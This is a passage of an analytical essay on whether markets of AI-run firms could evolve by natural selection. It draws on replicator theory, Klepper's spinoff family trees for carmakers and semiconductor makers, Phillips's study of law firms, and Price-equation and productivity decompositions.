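Hodgson and Knudsen report that Godfrey-Smith doesn't require replicators partly because replicators such as genes must themselves have evolved from something simpler, so some kind of evolution preceded them. Hodgson and Knudsen accept this. They use the Price equation, as he does, and see no great difficulty in combining his approach with theirs. They keep the narrower concept because they want to explain how societies became so complex in a few thousand years.

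So whether prompts or routines are true replicators can't settle whether AI-run firms would evolve. Suppose a new firm's agents rewrite every prompt in their own words but give refunds as generously as the parent firm does. The new firm has inherited a trait even though its agents copied no text exactly. It is less certain whether such loose inheritance could support a long series of improvements, and Hodgson and Knudsen's point about copying errors is relevant to that question.

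Matt Gers, who reviewed Hodgson and Knudsen's book, counts bicycles as reproducers because one can trace lineages of bicycle designs. Hodgson and Knudsen reply that a collection of bicycles will never produce another bicycle. In their view, the replicators are relations among people who share knowledge of how to use a device, and between those people and the device. A folder of prompts, like a bicycle, doesn't copy itself, so a human or AI with access to it must have a reason to copy it.

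### What an AI-run firm could pass on

An AI-run firm might pass at least five parts to a new firm: model weights, prompts and workflows, stored memory, code and tools, and contracts and charter. To support evolution among firms, any of these would have to meet Lewontin's conditions of variation, heredity and differences in reproduction. Nobody has measured this in a population of AI-run firms, so the table gives judgments based on how such firms work now.

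| Part of the firm | Does a new firm get a copy? | Do copies differ? | Do differences affect success? | Who controls the copying? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Usually not, because both firms connect to the same model | Only if firms train their own versions | Yes, often strongly | The developer, or the firm if the weights are public |
| Prompts and workflows | Yes, and it can be exact | Yes, after any edit | Yes, often strongly | The owner, or an agent with access to the files |
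| Stored memory | Only if the founder includes it | Yes, and more so every day | Sometimes, and old lessons can mislead | The owner, or an agent with access to the files |
| Code and tools | Yes for the firm's own code, no for rented tools | Yes for the firm's own code, rarely for rented tools | Often | The firm for its own code, suppliers for rented tools |
| Contracts and charter | It gets the wording but not the rights | Yes, where terms are negotiable | Often | Founders, the other parties and the authorities |

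Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model learns in training and that shape how it responds. A firm that rents a commercial model never holds its weights. If Luna founded a second shop that also ran on Claude, the same model would serve both. The second shop would inherit the choice of Claude, and other shops could choose Gemini instead, but Anthropic would decide how many copies of Claude's weights to run and when to retire them. Firms that share a rented model can't differ in its weights. A firm that downloads a public model and trains it on its own records has its own version to pass on.

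Prompts and workflows are the closest equivalent to routines. For example, an instruction to ask for a discount whenever a supplier misses two deliveries turns a signal from the environment into an action. A prompt that tells the first agent in a new firm which departments to set up, and in what order, is even closer to a generative replicator because it guides how the firm develops. However, a prompt has no effect without a model to interpret it, and the same prompt might lead to cautious purchasing with one model and reckless purchasing with another. A new firm that inherits all of its parent's prompts but uses a different model could therefore lose the behaviour that made the parent successful.

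Stored memory could allow Lamarckian inheritance, since it holds what a firm has learned while running. A lesson about ordering early in December would help almost any new shop, but a list of San Francisco suppliers would be little use to one in Stockholm. An agent might also fail to use the memory it has. Luna, for example, lost track of a policy it had written itself.

Computer scientists have already made code evolve. Reydon (2025), in *The Scope of Evolutionary Thinking*, describes evolutionary computing, in which the members of a population are pieces of software. An algorithm scores each piece for fitness, copies those that score well, removes those that score badly and adds random changes before the next round. In evolutionary robotics, sets of instructions evolve inside a computer and engineers build robots from them, much as someone might build a firm from a configuration. In both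 fields, designers decide what counts as success and ensure that it leads to copying. In a market, by contrast, code may spread to thousands of firms because it is free, even if the firm that wrote it has closed.

A charter sets out a company's purpose and powers. Its wording is as easy to copy as a prompt, whereas a lease binds a particular tenant to a particular building, so a new shop needs its own lease. Charters could have a large effect on fitness. Suppose one firm's charter requires it to spend half its profits on founding new firms, and another's requires it to pay all its profits to shareholders. The first may leave more offspring even if it is the worse business, and if those offspring keep the same charter, they will found more firms too.

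### What digital copying changes

Digital copying largely answers the objection that firms can't pass on their traits accurately. People who leave a human firm to found a spinoff can take only what they personally know, whereas an AI-run firm can give a new firm all of its prompts, code and memory. How accurately firms copy in practice is a separate question. Many software projects keep a record of who changed each file and when. If AI-run firms did the same, an observer could trace descent from firm to firm and study lineages instead of sets of firms.

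However, easier copying makes traits less likely to pass mainly from parent to offspring. A human-run competitor that wants another firm's routines has to hire away its staff or imitate it from outside, and loses a good deal either way. An AI-run competitor that obtains a firm's configuration can have all of it, as a subsidiary would. If the competitor uses the files to found a new firm, the firm that wrote them could still count as a parent. If it installs them in an existing firm, no firm has reproduced, and the trait has passed sideways, which biologists call horizontal transfer. If most new firms also assembled their configurations from such widely shared files, p in the formula above would fall towards zero.

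Secrecy could keep p high. A firm that gives its prompts and memory only to its own subsidiaries has something like the buffer that Reydon and Scholz find in biological populations. It would lose much of that buffer if an employee leaked the files or the firm licensed them to established competitors. So the heritability of traits among AI-run firms may depend as much on what firms keep private as on how well computers copy files.

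Better copying also doesn't make firms interactors. A firm is an interactor only if its success causes more copying of its configuration. This would happen if an AI-run firm spent its profits on founding subsidiaries, or if investors chose profitable firms to copy. But if a platform gave every new customer the same template and never revised it based on results, ten thousand firms could run on that template without their success or failure affecting what the next customer received.

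## What spinoff companies inherit in cars and semiconductors

Founders of spinoffs bring routines from their old employers, so researchers can draw an industry's family tree by tracing where each company's founders worked before. If good companies have more offspring than poor ones, and their offspring tend to be good too, the industry has some of the heredity that natural selection needs. These trees are the closest evidence from human-run companies of heredity between firms, because parents and offspring are separate businesses that can fail independently.

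The economist Steven Klepper drew such trees for American cars and semiconductors and compared them in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (2009). For cars, he began with a list of every make sold to the public in the United States between 1895 and 1966, then looked up each maker's origins in a historical catalogue. He counted a company as a spinoff if at least one founder had worked for another carmaker on the list. The main founder's previous employer is the parent, and other companies in the industry where the founders had worked can be secondary parents.

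Some of these assignments are doubtful. National Semiconductor was already making semiconductors in Connecticut when it hired Charles Sporck, the head of manufacturing at Fairchild Semiconductor, to rebuild it in Silicon Valley. Klepper follows the usual practice and treats National as Fairchild's offspring. But National could also be described as an existing firm that acquired Fairchild's methods by hiring a manager, which would be horizontal transfer rather than reproduction.

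### Carmakers and the Olds family

Of the 725 companies that entered the car industry, 714 did so by 1925. Klepper classes 142 of these as spinoffs and 224 as businesses (or the heads of businesses) from other trades, such as carriages, bicycles and engines. The other 348 were startups with neither background.

A few parent companies produced many of the spinoffs. By 1924, 96 carmakers had at least one spinoff, but 68 had only one. Olds Motor Works, the first carmaker in the Detroit area, entered the industry in 1901 and had seven spinoffs before General Motors bought it in 1908. Three of the seven became leading makers. Buick and General Motors together also had seven, but over a longer period. Cadillac, Ford and Maxwell-Briscoe had four each. All of these companies had links to Olds through former employees or subcontractors.

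Successful carmakers had more spinoffs. Klepper estimated each firm's chance of having a spinoff in a given year, allowing for its age, location and any recent takeover. The odds were about 2.8 times as high for firms that had recently produced one of the leading makes, and about seven times as high for firms that had produced one of the top two.

Spinoffs from leading firms were also more often well funded at the start. Of the 30 Detroit spinoffs with a leading parent, eight began with at least $300,000 in capital, compared with one of the other 22. The numbers are small, and the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061).

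Spinoffs had a 34% lower annual risk of leaving the industry than startups. Companies from other trades did about as well, so a carmaker parent was not the only useful background. The nine spinoffs with a leading parent and the most starting capital lasted longest, with an annual exit risk 87% lower than that of otherwise similar spinoffs. The risk was 43% lower for 24 others that had a leading or secondary parent and fairly large starting capital.

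The spinoffs in these two groups had both good parent firms and plenty of money. Klepper treats starting capital as a sign of the competence a spinoff inherited, but investors may have given people more money just because they came from famous firms. To separate the effect of the parent from the effect of the money, we would have to compare these spinoffs with well-funded spinoffs of weak parent firms, and there were hardly any.

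### Fairchild's descendants

Fairchild entered the semiconductor industry in 1957 and became an early leader in integrated circuits. It was the parent of 24 of the 91 semiconductor spinoffs that Klepper could identify. Three of its offspring, National, Intel and Signetics, had 20 known direct spinoffs between them by 1986. Fairchild never had more than 13% of the market, but in 1980 four of its offspring had a combined 32%.

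| | Cars | Integrated circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that entered | 725 (1895–1966) | 623 (1965–1987) |
| Whose origins are known | All entrants | Mainly Silicon Valley firms and larger sellers |
| Most spinoffs from one parent | 7 (Olds, and Buick with General Motors) | 24 (Fairchild) |
| Age at which a firm was likeliest to have a spinoff | About 18 years | About 15 years |
| Spinoff rate in the main cluster, compared with similar firms elsewhere | 2.8 times as high | 5.2 times as high, or 2.3 without Fairchild |

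Spinoffs whose parents were among the top 20 sellers had an 84% lower annual risk of leaving the industry than other entrants. This figure probably overstates their advantage, as Klepper acknowledges, because he could trace parents comprehensively only for companies with enough sales to appear on a consultancy's list. A spinoff that failed within a year would usually not have made the list.

The semiconductor data, unlike the car data, include a specific trait that spinoffs could inherit. Fairchild developed monolithic integrated circuits, which have all their components on one piece of semiconductor, and led the field in them. Nearly every Silicon Valley firm descended from Fairchild in some way, and 92% of the companies that entered the industry there made monolithic circuits from the start, compared with 47% elsewhere. Only 13% of the companies that started with other types ever made a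 monolithic one.

Klepper couldn't test directly whether spinoffs inherited this trait from their parents, because nearly all the known spinoffs and their parents made monolithic circuits, leaving too little variation to measure heritability. With Kowalski and Veloso, he used narrower product categories and found that spinoffs were significantly more likely to make the particular types of circuit that their parents made. This is better evidence of heredity than survival is, because companies can survive for reasons unrelated to resembling their parents.

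Klepper reports similar patterns in other industries. He and Guido Buenstorf concluded that spinoffs and heredity were important in the concentration of American tire makers around Akron, Ohio. He also lists several studies, including work on disk drives by Rajshree Agarwal and colleagues, in which more competent firms had better-performing spinoffs. He thinks the television set industry became less concentrated in one place partly because it lacked successful spinoffs.

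### Spinoffs that never open

To explain why better firms have more offspring, Klepper uses a model in which firms have either high or low competence. A spinoff can be highly competent only if its parent is, and even then only with probability p. Employees of good and poor firms are equally likely to think of leaving, but they go ahead only if they expect a profit. If a highly competent venture goes ahead with probability h and a less competent one with probability l, the chance that a planned spinoff from a good firm opens is

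p × h + (1 − p) × l

For a poor firm, the chance that a planned spinoff opens is l. If p is a half, h is 80% and l is 20%, half of the spinoffs planned at good firms will open, compared with a fifth at poor firms. Good firms then have two and a half times as many offspring, even though their employees are no keener to leave.

The same filter makes heredity look stronger than it is. In this example, only half of the spinoffs planned at good firms are highly competent, but four fifths of those that open are. Heritability is therefore 0.5 among planned companies and 0.8 among the companies in the family tree. Real family trees probably exaggerate heredity too, since they leave out the companies that founders decided not to start.

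An AI-run firm might be able to open a subsidiary so cheaply that nobody checks whether it is likely to make a profit. More bad copies would then open, and screening for profitability would add little to heritability. Heritability could still be higher than in the car industry, but only if the copying were much more reliable.

### Routines, able founders and location

A good carmaker's spinoffs could do well without inheriting any routines. Good carmakers may attract able people who would have succeeded wherever they had worked before. The parent and its spinoffs may also both benefit from being in a city with skilled workers and good suppliers.

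Klepper tested the effect of location by comparing companies with different origins in the same place. If Detroit itself had helped carmakers survive, it should have helped startups and companies from other trades as well as spinoffs. Carmakers in the Detroit area had a 32% lower annual risk of exit. But once Klepper allowed for origins, Detroit carmakers that were not spinoffs survived no better than similar companies elsewhere. Silicon Valley's 28% advantage also disappeared once he allowed for spinoffs with leading parents, but this comparison is weaker because so few entrants there had other origins.

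Location did seem to affect how often firms had offspring. Carmakers in the Detroit area had spinoffs at 2.8 times the rate of similar firms elsewhere, which Klepper's theory did not predict. Local investors or the example of colleagues who had already left might explain the difference. In Silicon Valley, employment law may also matter, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining or founding a competitor. A firm's reproduction then depends partly on its location, so Godfrey-Smith's S is lower than the family trees alone suggest. Location also passes from parent to offspring, since 49 of the 54 spinoffs in the Detroit area had a parent there.

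Other researchers give location more weight. In *The Determinants of Geographic Concentration of Industry*, Cabral, Wang and Xu (2011) fitted a model to the history of the car industry. They concluded that spinoffs contributed to its geographic concentration but that traditional local advantages were the main cause. They think the local economy and related industries helped new carmakers to start.

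Pillai argues in *Scaling Production* that some of the key firms Klepper counts as spinoffs may not be spinoffs, and that he should have considered how many cars each firm made as well as how long it survived. According to Pillai, Detroit led the industry by 1903 and succeeded because several of its firms worked out how to manufacture cars. Klepper's own figures fit an early lead, since Detroit-area firms had 58% of the market in 1905, and Olds and Cadillac alone had 42%. The possible misclassification is a more serious problem for heredity. Spinoffs may resemble their parents even if they explain little about Detroit's rise, but we can't measure the resemblance if we have the wrong parents.

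Klepper has no comparable test for founders' ability. His model assumes that founders learn from the firms they leave. General talent wouldn't explain why spinoffs make the same types of circuit as their parents, but specialized training might. An engineer who knew how to design one type of circuit could keep making it without copying anything else about the old firm.

### Law firms and the cost of having offspring

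*A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances* (Phillips 2002) comes closer to separating routines from ability. The sociologist Damon Phillips followed 513 law firms, all in Silicon Valley, from 1946 to 1996. He counted 137 as offspring because at least one founder had worked at another local firm within the previous three years. During their first six years, offspring had about a 38% lower annual risk of failure than firms whose founders had no such experience. After that, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

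Phillips expected senior lawyers to take more with them than junior ones when they left to start a firm. Offspring founded by name partners, the lawyers whose names are in the parent firm's title, resembled their parents more than other offspring did. They worked in more of the same areas of law and had a more similar ratio of junior lawyers to partners. They were also the least likely to fail. Phillips allowed for the founders' average age, so general experience doesn't explain the difference, but talent might, because age is a poor measure of it.

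Two other results are harder to explain by talent. Offspring were about twice as likely to fail in any year if their parent had failed shortly before they opened. Failing firms may employ weaker lawyers, but Phillips suggests that the founders also brought the routines that had ruined the parent. A large parent also helped lower-ranked founders but made name partners' new firms more likely to fail. If ability were all that mattered, name partners from large firms should have done especially well. Phillips thinks they were too attached to routines that suited a large, bureaucratic firm but not a small one. His evidence for this comes from only 137 offspring, but it suggests that founders pass on bad routines as well as good ones.

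Having offspring also harmed the parent. Just after a lawyer left to found a new firm, the old firm's annual risk of failure was about four times as high as it would otherwise have been, and this effect shrank by about a tenth each year. When the new firm worked in more than half of the parent's areas of law, the risk was about seven times as high. Phillips allowed for other departures at the same rank, so the loss of a lawyer doesn't by itself explain the harm. Some lawyers may have been leaving firms that were already failing. Phillips found that a high predicted risk of failure didn't significantly raise a firm's chance of having offspring, but the estimate was positive and imprecise.

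A firm's fitness includes its own survival. If senior people leave a law firm to start another and the original firm survives, it contributes two firms to the next round. If their departure destroys it, it contributes only one, the same as a firm that survives without offspring. Counting only spinoffs would therefore exaggerate the fitness of firms whose senior people leave.

Copying an AI-run firm's configuration would leave the original files and agents in place, so the parent would not lose people, but it could still lose customers to the copy. In the law firms, the founder's rank and the overlap in business both predicted the parent's failure when Phillips considered them together, which suggests that competition would still harm the parent even if nobody left.

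### Founders who disagree with the parent

Employees sometimes leave a company to do something different. Klepper's *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (2007) attributes car spinoffs to disagreements inside existing firms. At both Olds and Fairchild, outsiders who knew little about the industry controlled the money. Founders and other senior people left to pursue ideas that the company had rejected, and some of those ideas turned out to be very good.

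A spinoff founded over a disagreement resembles its parent in most respects but deliberately differs on the disputed trait. Suppose a carmaker's engineers want to build a cheap car and its investors refuse. The engineers may keep the same suppliers, machine tools and hiring practices in their new firm, so these traits are highly heritable, while price is not. If spinoffs across the industry keep choosing lower prices than their parents, the average price falls even if every firm produces the same number of spinoffs. In the Price equation, this change belongs to the term for differences between parents and offspring, not to the covariance that measures selection.

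Disagreement also helps to explain how Fairchild's spinoffs won so much more of the market than Fairchild ever had, which inheritance can't explain. If spinoffs only copied their parents, we might expect them to take their parents' customers and add little to the industry. Klepper accepts that Fairchild's spinoffs must have done some things differently from their parent.

But disagreement weakens the link between success and reproduction. Texas Instruments was at the forefront of semiconductors for decades and always had a larger market share than Fairchild. Yet three of its spinoffs were large enough to make the consultancy's list, compared with 14 of Fairchild's. Klepper suggests that turmoil at Fairchild may be part of the reason. If so, selection could favour companies that reject their employees' best ideas, provided those employees then leave and start successful companies.

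The agents in a copy of an AI-run firm would have less reason to disagree with the parent firm, since they would start with the same model, prompts and memory. An owner could tell a new subsidiary to try an idea that the parent had turned down, or a licensee could change the configuration to suit its own needs. Without such changes, the offspring would lack the deliberate variation that made Fairchild's descendants so successful.

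### When files pass instead of memories

An AI-run firm that copied its whole configuration would pass on its bad routines as completely as its good ones. Human founders can leave behind the routines they disliked, though Phillips's results suggest that they often don't.

Copied files would also lack some of what human founders bring. Lawyers may take clients with them when they leave a firm, and a former Olds manager could show investors an impressive career. Klepper's and Phillips's data don't separate these advantages from any routines the founders brought, so they can't show how well a spinoff would do if it inherited the routines alone. A complete configuration might help a new AI-run firm more than any human founder could if know-how was the main advantage, but it might help very little if the main advantage was money, clients or reputation. Researchers could test this by giving the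 same configuration to several new AI-run firms with different amounts of capital, which nobody could do with the founders of a car company.

Human spinoffs also usually begin when an employee decides to leave, whether or not the parent firm approves. The owner of an AI-run firm would normally decide whether to copy it, and might prefer to expand it. In the car industry, firms eventually grew instead of producing spinoffs. *The Evolution of the U.S. Automobile Industry and Detroit as Its Capital* (Klepper 2001) attributes this to increasing returns to size, since a large carmaker could spread the cost of each technical improvement over more cars, until newcomers could no longer compete. The number of carmakers fell from 272 in 1909 to nine in 1941, and only 15 entered between 1923 and 1966. Ford and General Motors had been among the industry's most prolific parents, but became its largest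 firms by growing. AI-run firms might stop having offspring for the same reason if a large firm could apply each improvement across its whole business for less than a new firm would spend developing its own.

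## Whether markets accumulate improvements or only remove weak firms

When most firms in an industry close, as most American carmakers did between 1909 and 1941, the survivors may be better on average than the original firms, even if no firm has improved. Cumulative selection, in which each round builds on the results of the one before, also raises the average, so we can't tell from a rising average alone whether improvements are accumulating or weak firms are just being removed.

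In *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection* (1986), the palaeontologists Elisabeth Vrba and Stephen Jay Gould use "sorting" to mean that some members of a population die sooner or leave more offspring than others. Sorting is an outcome, and selection is one possible cause of it. Vrba and Gould distinguished the two because what happens to organisms or genes may cause sorting among species. Something similar could happen if a developer withdrew a model and the AI-run firms that depended on it closed. If most of those firms also gave generous refunds, strict refund policies would become more common, even though generous refunds had not harmed any firm's business.

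Even when selection is the cause, it may be only subset selection, which removes the worst variants and adds no new ones.

### Four firms and the Price equation

The Price equation, which earlier gave the change in the share of double-checking bookkeepers, helps to separate these possibilities. With plain counts of firms instead of relative fitness, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

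Here z is a firm's value for some trait, z̄ is the average of z across all firms, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one round to the next. A firm's fitness, w, is the number of firms it contributes to the next round, including itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average fitness. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. Δz is the average trait value of the firms that a firm contributes, minus that firm's own value. E means the average over all firms in the earlier round. We call the part with the covariance the selection term and the other part the transmission term.

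Suppose four AI-run firms catch 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the mistakes in their suppliers' invoices, an average rate of 25%. The weakest firm closes, the middle two survive, and the best survives and founds one new firm, so the four contribute 0, 1, 1 and 2 firms to the new population. The new average rate depends on how closely the new firm resembles its parent.

| What happens after the weakest firm closes | Selection term | Transmission term | New average |
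|---|---|---|---|
| The best firm founds an exact copy | 0.075 | 0 | 0.325 |
| The best firm founds one that starts at the old average | 0.075 | −0.0375 | 0.2875 |
| Nobody founds a firm | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |

A new firm that starts at the old average of 0.25 cancels half of the gain. The average rises more if the weakest firm closes and no new firm replaces it, and the equation still gives a positive selection term. The covariance therefore measures sorting, whatever the cause, and we need other evidence to find out why the weakest firm closed.

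The average can't pass 0.4, however often any of these rounds repeats. If firms are copied exactly, those that catch 40% of mistakes eventually replace the rest, and the average stops rising. If nobody founds a firm, the average reaches 0.4 only when a single firm is left.

To go further, some firm has to catch more mistakes than any firm did at the start. Suppose that in each round the weakest firm closes and the best founds a new one, which is equally likely to catch five percentage points more mistakes than its parent or five fewer. These changes average out to zero, so the transmission term contributes nothing in the long run. But each new firm is founded by whichever firm is then the best, and after ten rounds the best firm will catch 65% of mistakes on average. Selection has then taken the population well outside its original range, even though copying was as likely to make a firm worse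 as better.

### Where productivity growth comes from

Economists have made a very similar calculation for human-run industries, with productivity as the trait. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, used census records of American factories. They define an industry's productivity, P, as the average of its plants' productivities, p, after giving each plant a weight equal to its share, s, of the industry's output or labour. If 0 marks the start of a period and 1 the end, the change in P is

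ΔP = Σ s₀Δp + Σ (p₀ − P₀)Δs + Σ ΔpΔs + Σ s₁(p₁ − P₀) − Σ s₀(p₀ − P₀)

The first sum, the "within" part, is the improvement plants would have made if their shares had stayed the same. The "between" part is positive when business moves to plants that were already better than average. The "cross" part is positive when plants that improve also grow. The last two sums cover plants that opened and plants that closed, and together they make up net entry.

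For the plants that existed at the start, this calculation is the Price equation with growth in share in place of the number of offspring. The between part and the closures make up the selection term, and the within and cross parts make up the transmission term. New plants don't fit the equation because the calculation doesn't trace them to a parent.

Foster and colleagues calculated the shares for 1977 to 1987 in two ways. The first weights each plant by its share at the start of the decade, as in the formula. The second weights each plant by the average of its starting and ending shares, which reduces the effect of data errors but divides the cross part between the other two parts.

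| Productivity measure and weights | Within | Between | Cross | Net entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for all inputs, starting shares | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Output for all inputs, average shares | 65% | 10% | – | 25% |
| Output per hour, starting shares | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |
| Output per hour, average shares | 70% | 0% | – | 30% |

About half or more of the growth came from plants that improved. Business shifting to plants that were already better contributed little by any of these measures. Net entry contributed 25% to 30%, with little difference between methods. Foster and colleagues also cite several studies in which less productive plants were more likely to close, even after allowing for size and age. So markets remove weak producers, and on average better ones replace them.

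Turnover matters more over longer periods. In the American data, plants that closed within a year employed only 2% of workers, while plants that closed within a decade had employed 28% at its start. New plants also tend to become more productive with age, partly because they learn and partly because the worst of them soon close. A study that compared AI-run firms from one month to the next could miss the effect of turnover for the same reasons.

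If American manufacturing underwent cumulative selection, some of the effect should appear in new plants' contribution to productivity growth. A new plant that copied a good existing one and added an improvement would increase that contribution, but so would a new plant whose engineers had worked everything out for themselves. Klepper's family trees suggest that some new firms inherit their methods, but we can't tell from the productivity figures how many do.

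*Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) covers 36,144 manufacturing companies with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Britain and the United States from 2000 to 2007. In the median industry, shifts of employment between companies accounted for 10% of productivity growth in France, 9% in the United States, 6% in Britain and −1% in Germany. The team couldn't measure entry and exit with these data, so they attributed the rest of the growth to improvement within companies. No industry stood out in all four countries. In textiles, shifts between companies contributed 57% in France but had a negative effect in the other three.

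The two studies also use different units of analysis. If a company closes a poor factory and opens a better one, the change appears as an exit and an entry in the American factory data, but as an improvement within one company in company data. So some of what looks like learning in company data may be selection among factories, teams or, in an AI-run firm, agents. A two-level form of the Price equation can separate this from selection among firms.

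### Why better companies hardly outgrow worse ones

Many economic models assume that more productive firms take business from the rest. Dosi and colleagues express the idea as a replicator equation:

Δsᵢ = f(πᵢ − Π̄) sᵢ

In a model of market selection, a firm's market share grows when its productivity is above the industry average and shrinks when it is below, and the change is larger the further the firm is from the average. Productivity differs enough between firms for this to matter. In a typical British industry, a company one standard deviation above the mean produced over three times as much per worker as a company one standard deviation below it.

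But productivity explained only 14% to 19% of the variation in sales growth in the median industry, and nearly all of that came from recent changes in productivity, not from its level. A company whose productivity rose by 1% grew about 0.2 percentage points faster that year, but higher productivity in the previous year slowed its growth by about the same amount. A company that stayed more productive than its competitors therefore grew hardly any faster than one that stayed less productive.

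Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues (2010), in *Corporate performances and market selection*, found that greater efficiency led to lastingly higher profits among Italian and French companies but had a much weaker connection, if any, with growth. Profit raises a firm's fitness only if somebody spends it on expansion or on new firms.

Even a weak link between productivity and growth can produce some selection, because the effect depends on their covariance, which equals the correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations. In France, the standard deviation was about 0.2 for growth and 0.5 for the logarithm of productivity. If the level of productivity explained just 1% of the variation in growth, the correlation would be 0.1 and the covariance 0.01. Average productivity would then rise by roughly 1% a year because more productive companies grew faster. These gains would add up over decades if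 companies kept their advantages and new differences kept appearing. But Dosi and colleagues estimated that productivity levels explain a share of the variation very close to zero, so the true effect was probably smaller. In a population of only a few dozen firms, chance would easily hide it.

The link between productivity and growth may be stronger than it looks. Dosi and colleagues adjusted sales with one price index for each industry, so a company that used its efficiency to undercut competitors would seem less productive than it was. If its low prices made it grow, the data would show an apparently mediocre company growing fast. Their figures also leave out closures, where low productivity seems to matter most, and very small companies. Among the companies they included, selection was stronger for small and medium-sized ones.

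Employment is also a poor measure of success when better methods need fewer people. In 1980 the average American steelworker worked at a plant with 7,000 workers, and by 1985 at one with 4,000. Foster and colleagues link this decline to large productivity gains at the plants that stayed open. If success were measured by share of employment, some of the most improved plants would count as unsuccessful. The measure would be even more misleading for AI-run firms, which may have almost no employees.

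Other problems can make productivity seem to affect growth more than it does. A busy year raises both sales growth and output per worker, so the two can rise together even if efficiency didn't cause the growth. Dosi and colleagues expect that leaving out factors such as research spending would mostly lead them to overestimate the effect of productivity. But Foster, Grim and colleagues compared several methods of calculation and found with all of them that the movement of business between producers contributed significantly to productivity growth, though the size of the contribution varied. The evidence fits weak selection better than no selection, and all of it comes from firms that people ran.

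### Selection among firms that only last

Some philosophers and biologists would say that a market undergoes natural selection even if it only loses its weaker firms. Frédéric Bouchard defines fitness by how well things persist and treats reproduction as one way of persisting. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) describes Bouchard's main example, the quaking aspen, which can last for thousands of years. On this view, an AI-run firm that stayed open for a century without founding another would be highly fit.

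W. Ford Doolittle reaches a similar position by considering the Gaia hypothesis, James Lovelock's idea that life helps keep the Earth habitable. Gaia fails Lewontin's test because life on Earth as a whole has no offspring. In *Darwinizing Gaia*, Doolittle argues that the hypothesis could make Darwinian sense if Lewontin's conditions covered differences in persistence as well as reproduction.

The dispute is partly about words. Even defenders of the standard view, such as Zhang and Li (2025) in *Defending the Importance of Lineage-Forming Reproduction in Evolution by Natural Selection*, accept that things that don't reproduce can undergo a weak form of natural selection, but they deny that this form can produce complex adaptations. Papale makes the same criticism of Bouchard. Following Godfrey-Smith, he distinguishes explaining how common a trait is from explaining how it arose. Persistence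 can explain why cautious firms are common after a slump, but a population that only loses members will usually die out before any of them accumulates improvements. The aspen avoids this because its trunks send out further trunks, which amounts to reproduction on a smaller scale.

The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat thinks the weak form can lead to the strong one. His *From Survivors to Replicators* (2014) uses simple computer models to show that selection can act on "survivors", which have neither offspring nor heredity, and that reproduction and heredity can later evolve if mutations keep adding new variation. Papale explains that survivors in these models rarely evolve adaptations, and only when the population is large and there is enough mutation. An AI-run firm could acquire the ability to found other firms much more easily, because its owner could add it.

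Systems that survive and keep changing can also improve without producing offspring. A team including Wilkinson, Williams and Lenton modelled planets with life and found that "selection by survival alone" can make further survival more likely. The longer a system lasts, the more time it has to acquire another property that helps it last. AI-run firms might benefit from this more than planets do, because their agents can rewrite prompts and workflows on purpose. But unless firms copied one another, each would have to find every improvement for itself, and its improvements would be lost when it closed.

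Papale thinks that complex adaptation requires more than persistence, but not ordinary reproduction. The population needs some way to replace its members and retain the results of earlier selection. He builds on Mathieu Charbonneau's *Populations without Reproduction* (2014), which includes a thought experiment about bacteria that can't divide. A researcher exposes them to a poison, records in a spreadsheet how many of each type survive, and synthesizes a new batch in the same proportions. After enough rounds, the most resistant type dominates, even though no bacterium has a parent.

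A platform could manage AI-run firms in much the same way. Each month, it could count the surviving firms with each configuration and open new firms in the same proportions, without copying any particular firm. Zhang and Li object that the bacteria don't evolve, because the researcher carries out every step that evolution requires. They compare the bacteria to a swimmer whose every movement someone else controls from underwater.

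This objection seems weaker for firms. Godfrey-Smith allows for selection by breeders and for viruses that depend on outside machinery, so help from a platform can't by itself rule out evolution. Zhang and Li also limit their argument to biology. A bigger problem is that the spreadsheet lists only types that already exist, so the population, like the four firms with exact copies, can't improve on its best original member. If the platform also slightly changed some configurations and added the successful changes to its list, improvements could accumulate even though no firm had an identifiable parent.

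If the platform mixes parts from different firms, those parts may also have too little time together to adapt to each other. Papale describes a model by Joan Roughgarden in which animals and their microbes go into separate pools after each round, and each new animal receives microbes at random. Helpful microbes still become more common. But Zhang and Li point out that many complex adaptations would need particular animals and microbes to stay together long enough to adapt to each other. A purchasing prompt that works well only with one firm's stored memory would face the same problem if the platform kept pairing it with other memories.

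### What to look for in AI-run firms

If a market of AI-run firms only removed its weak members, its best firms would not improve. Average performance would rise towards that of the best original firms, and the differences between firms would shrink. If firms learned without evolving, the survivors would improve regardless of which had founded the most new firms.

Under cumulative selection, later firms should outperform every firm in the first round. A new foundation model could suddenly produce the same result, so researchers would have to run the original configurations on the current model and compare them with their descendants on the same tasks. Profit after computing costs would be a better measure than output per worker, though researchers would still need to check it against how many new firms each firm founded.

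Improvements should also build on one another along lines of descent. Suppose one change to a configuration makes another useful, and each firm with the first change has a one in a thousand chance of finding the second in any round. If only one firm has the first change, the chance that any firm finds the second is 0.1% per round. If selection has spread the first change to 500 firms, the chance is about 39%. Selection raises this chance only by increasing the number of firms that could find the second change. Edit records could show whether later improvements mostly appear in families that had grown because of earlier ones.

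Even that pattern could arise if all firms improved over time and some families grew by luck. An experiment could rule this out by comparing two populations with the same model, number of new firms and rules for changing configurations. In one, the most successful firms would found the new ones, and in the other, a lottery would pick the founders. If both improved equally fast, selection among firms would not have contributed to the improvement.

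## How faithfully organizations copy themselves and each other

Improvements can accumulate only if new firms keep most of what earlier firms got right. The founders of car and semiconductor spinoffs kept some of it, but they worked largely from memory and weren't trying to make a copy. Other companies copy themselves on purpose, with manuals, training and inspections, and management researchers have studied how well they succeed.

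*Replication as Strategy* (Winter and Szulanski, 2001) sets out a theory of deliberate copying. A company first explores until it has a business model that works, then stops changing the model and copies it on a large scale. It copies from a template, which is its best approximation of the "Arrow core". *Tracking a Moving Arrow Core* (Foss, 2009) explains the Arrow core as the full and correct specification of which features are worth copying and where they would work. Nobody can know the Arrow core in advance, so companies have to learn it from experience.

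### Chip plants, photocopiers and franchises

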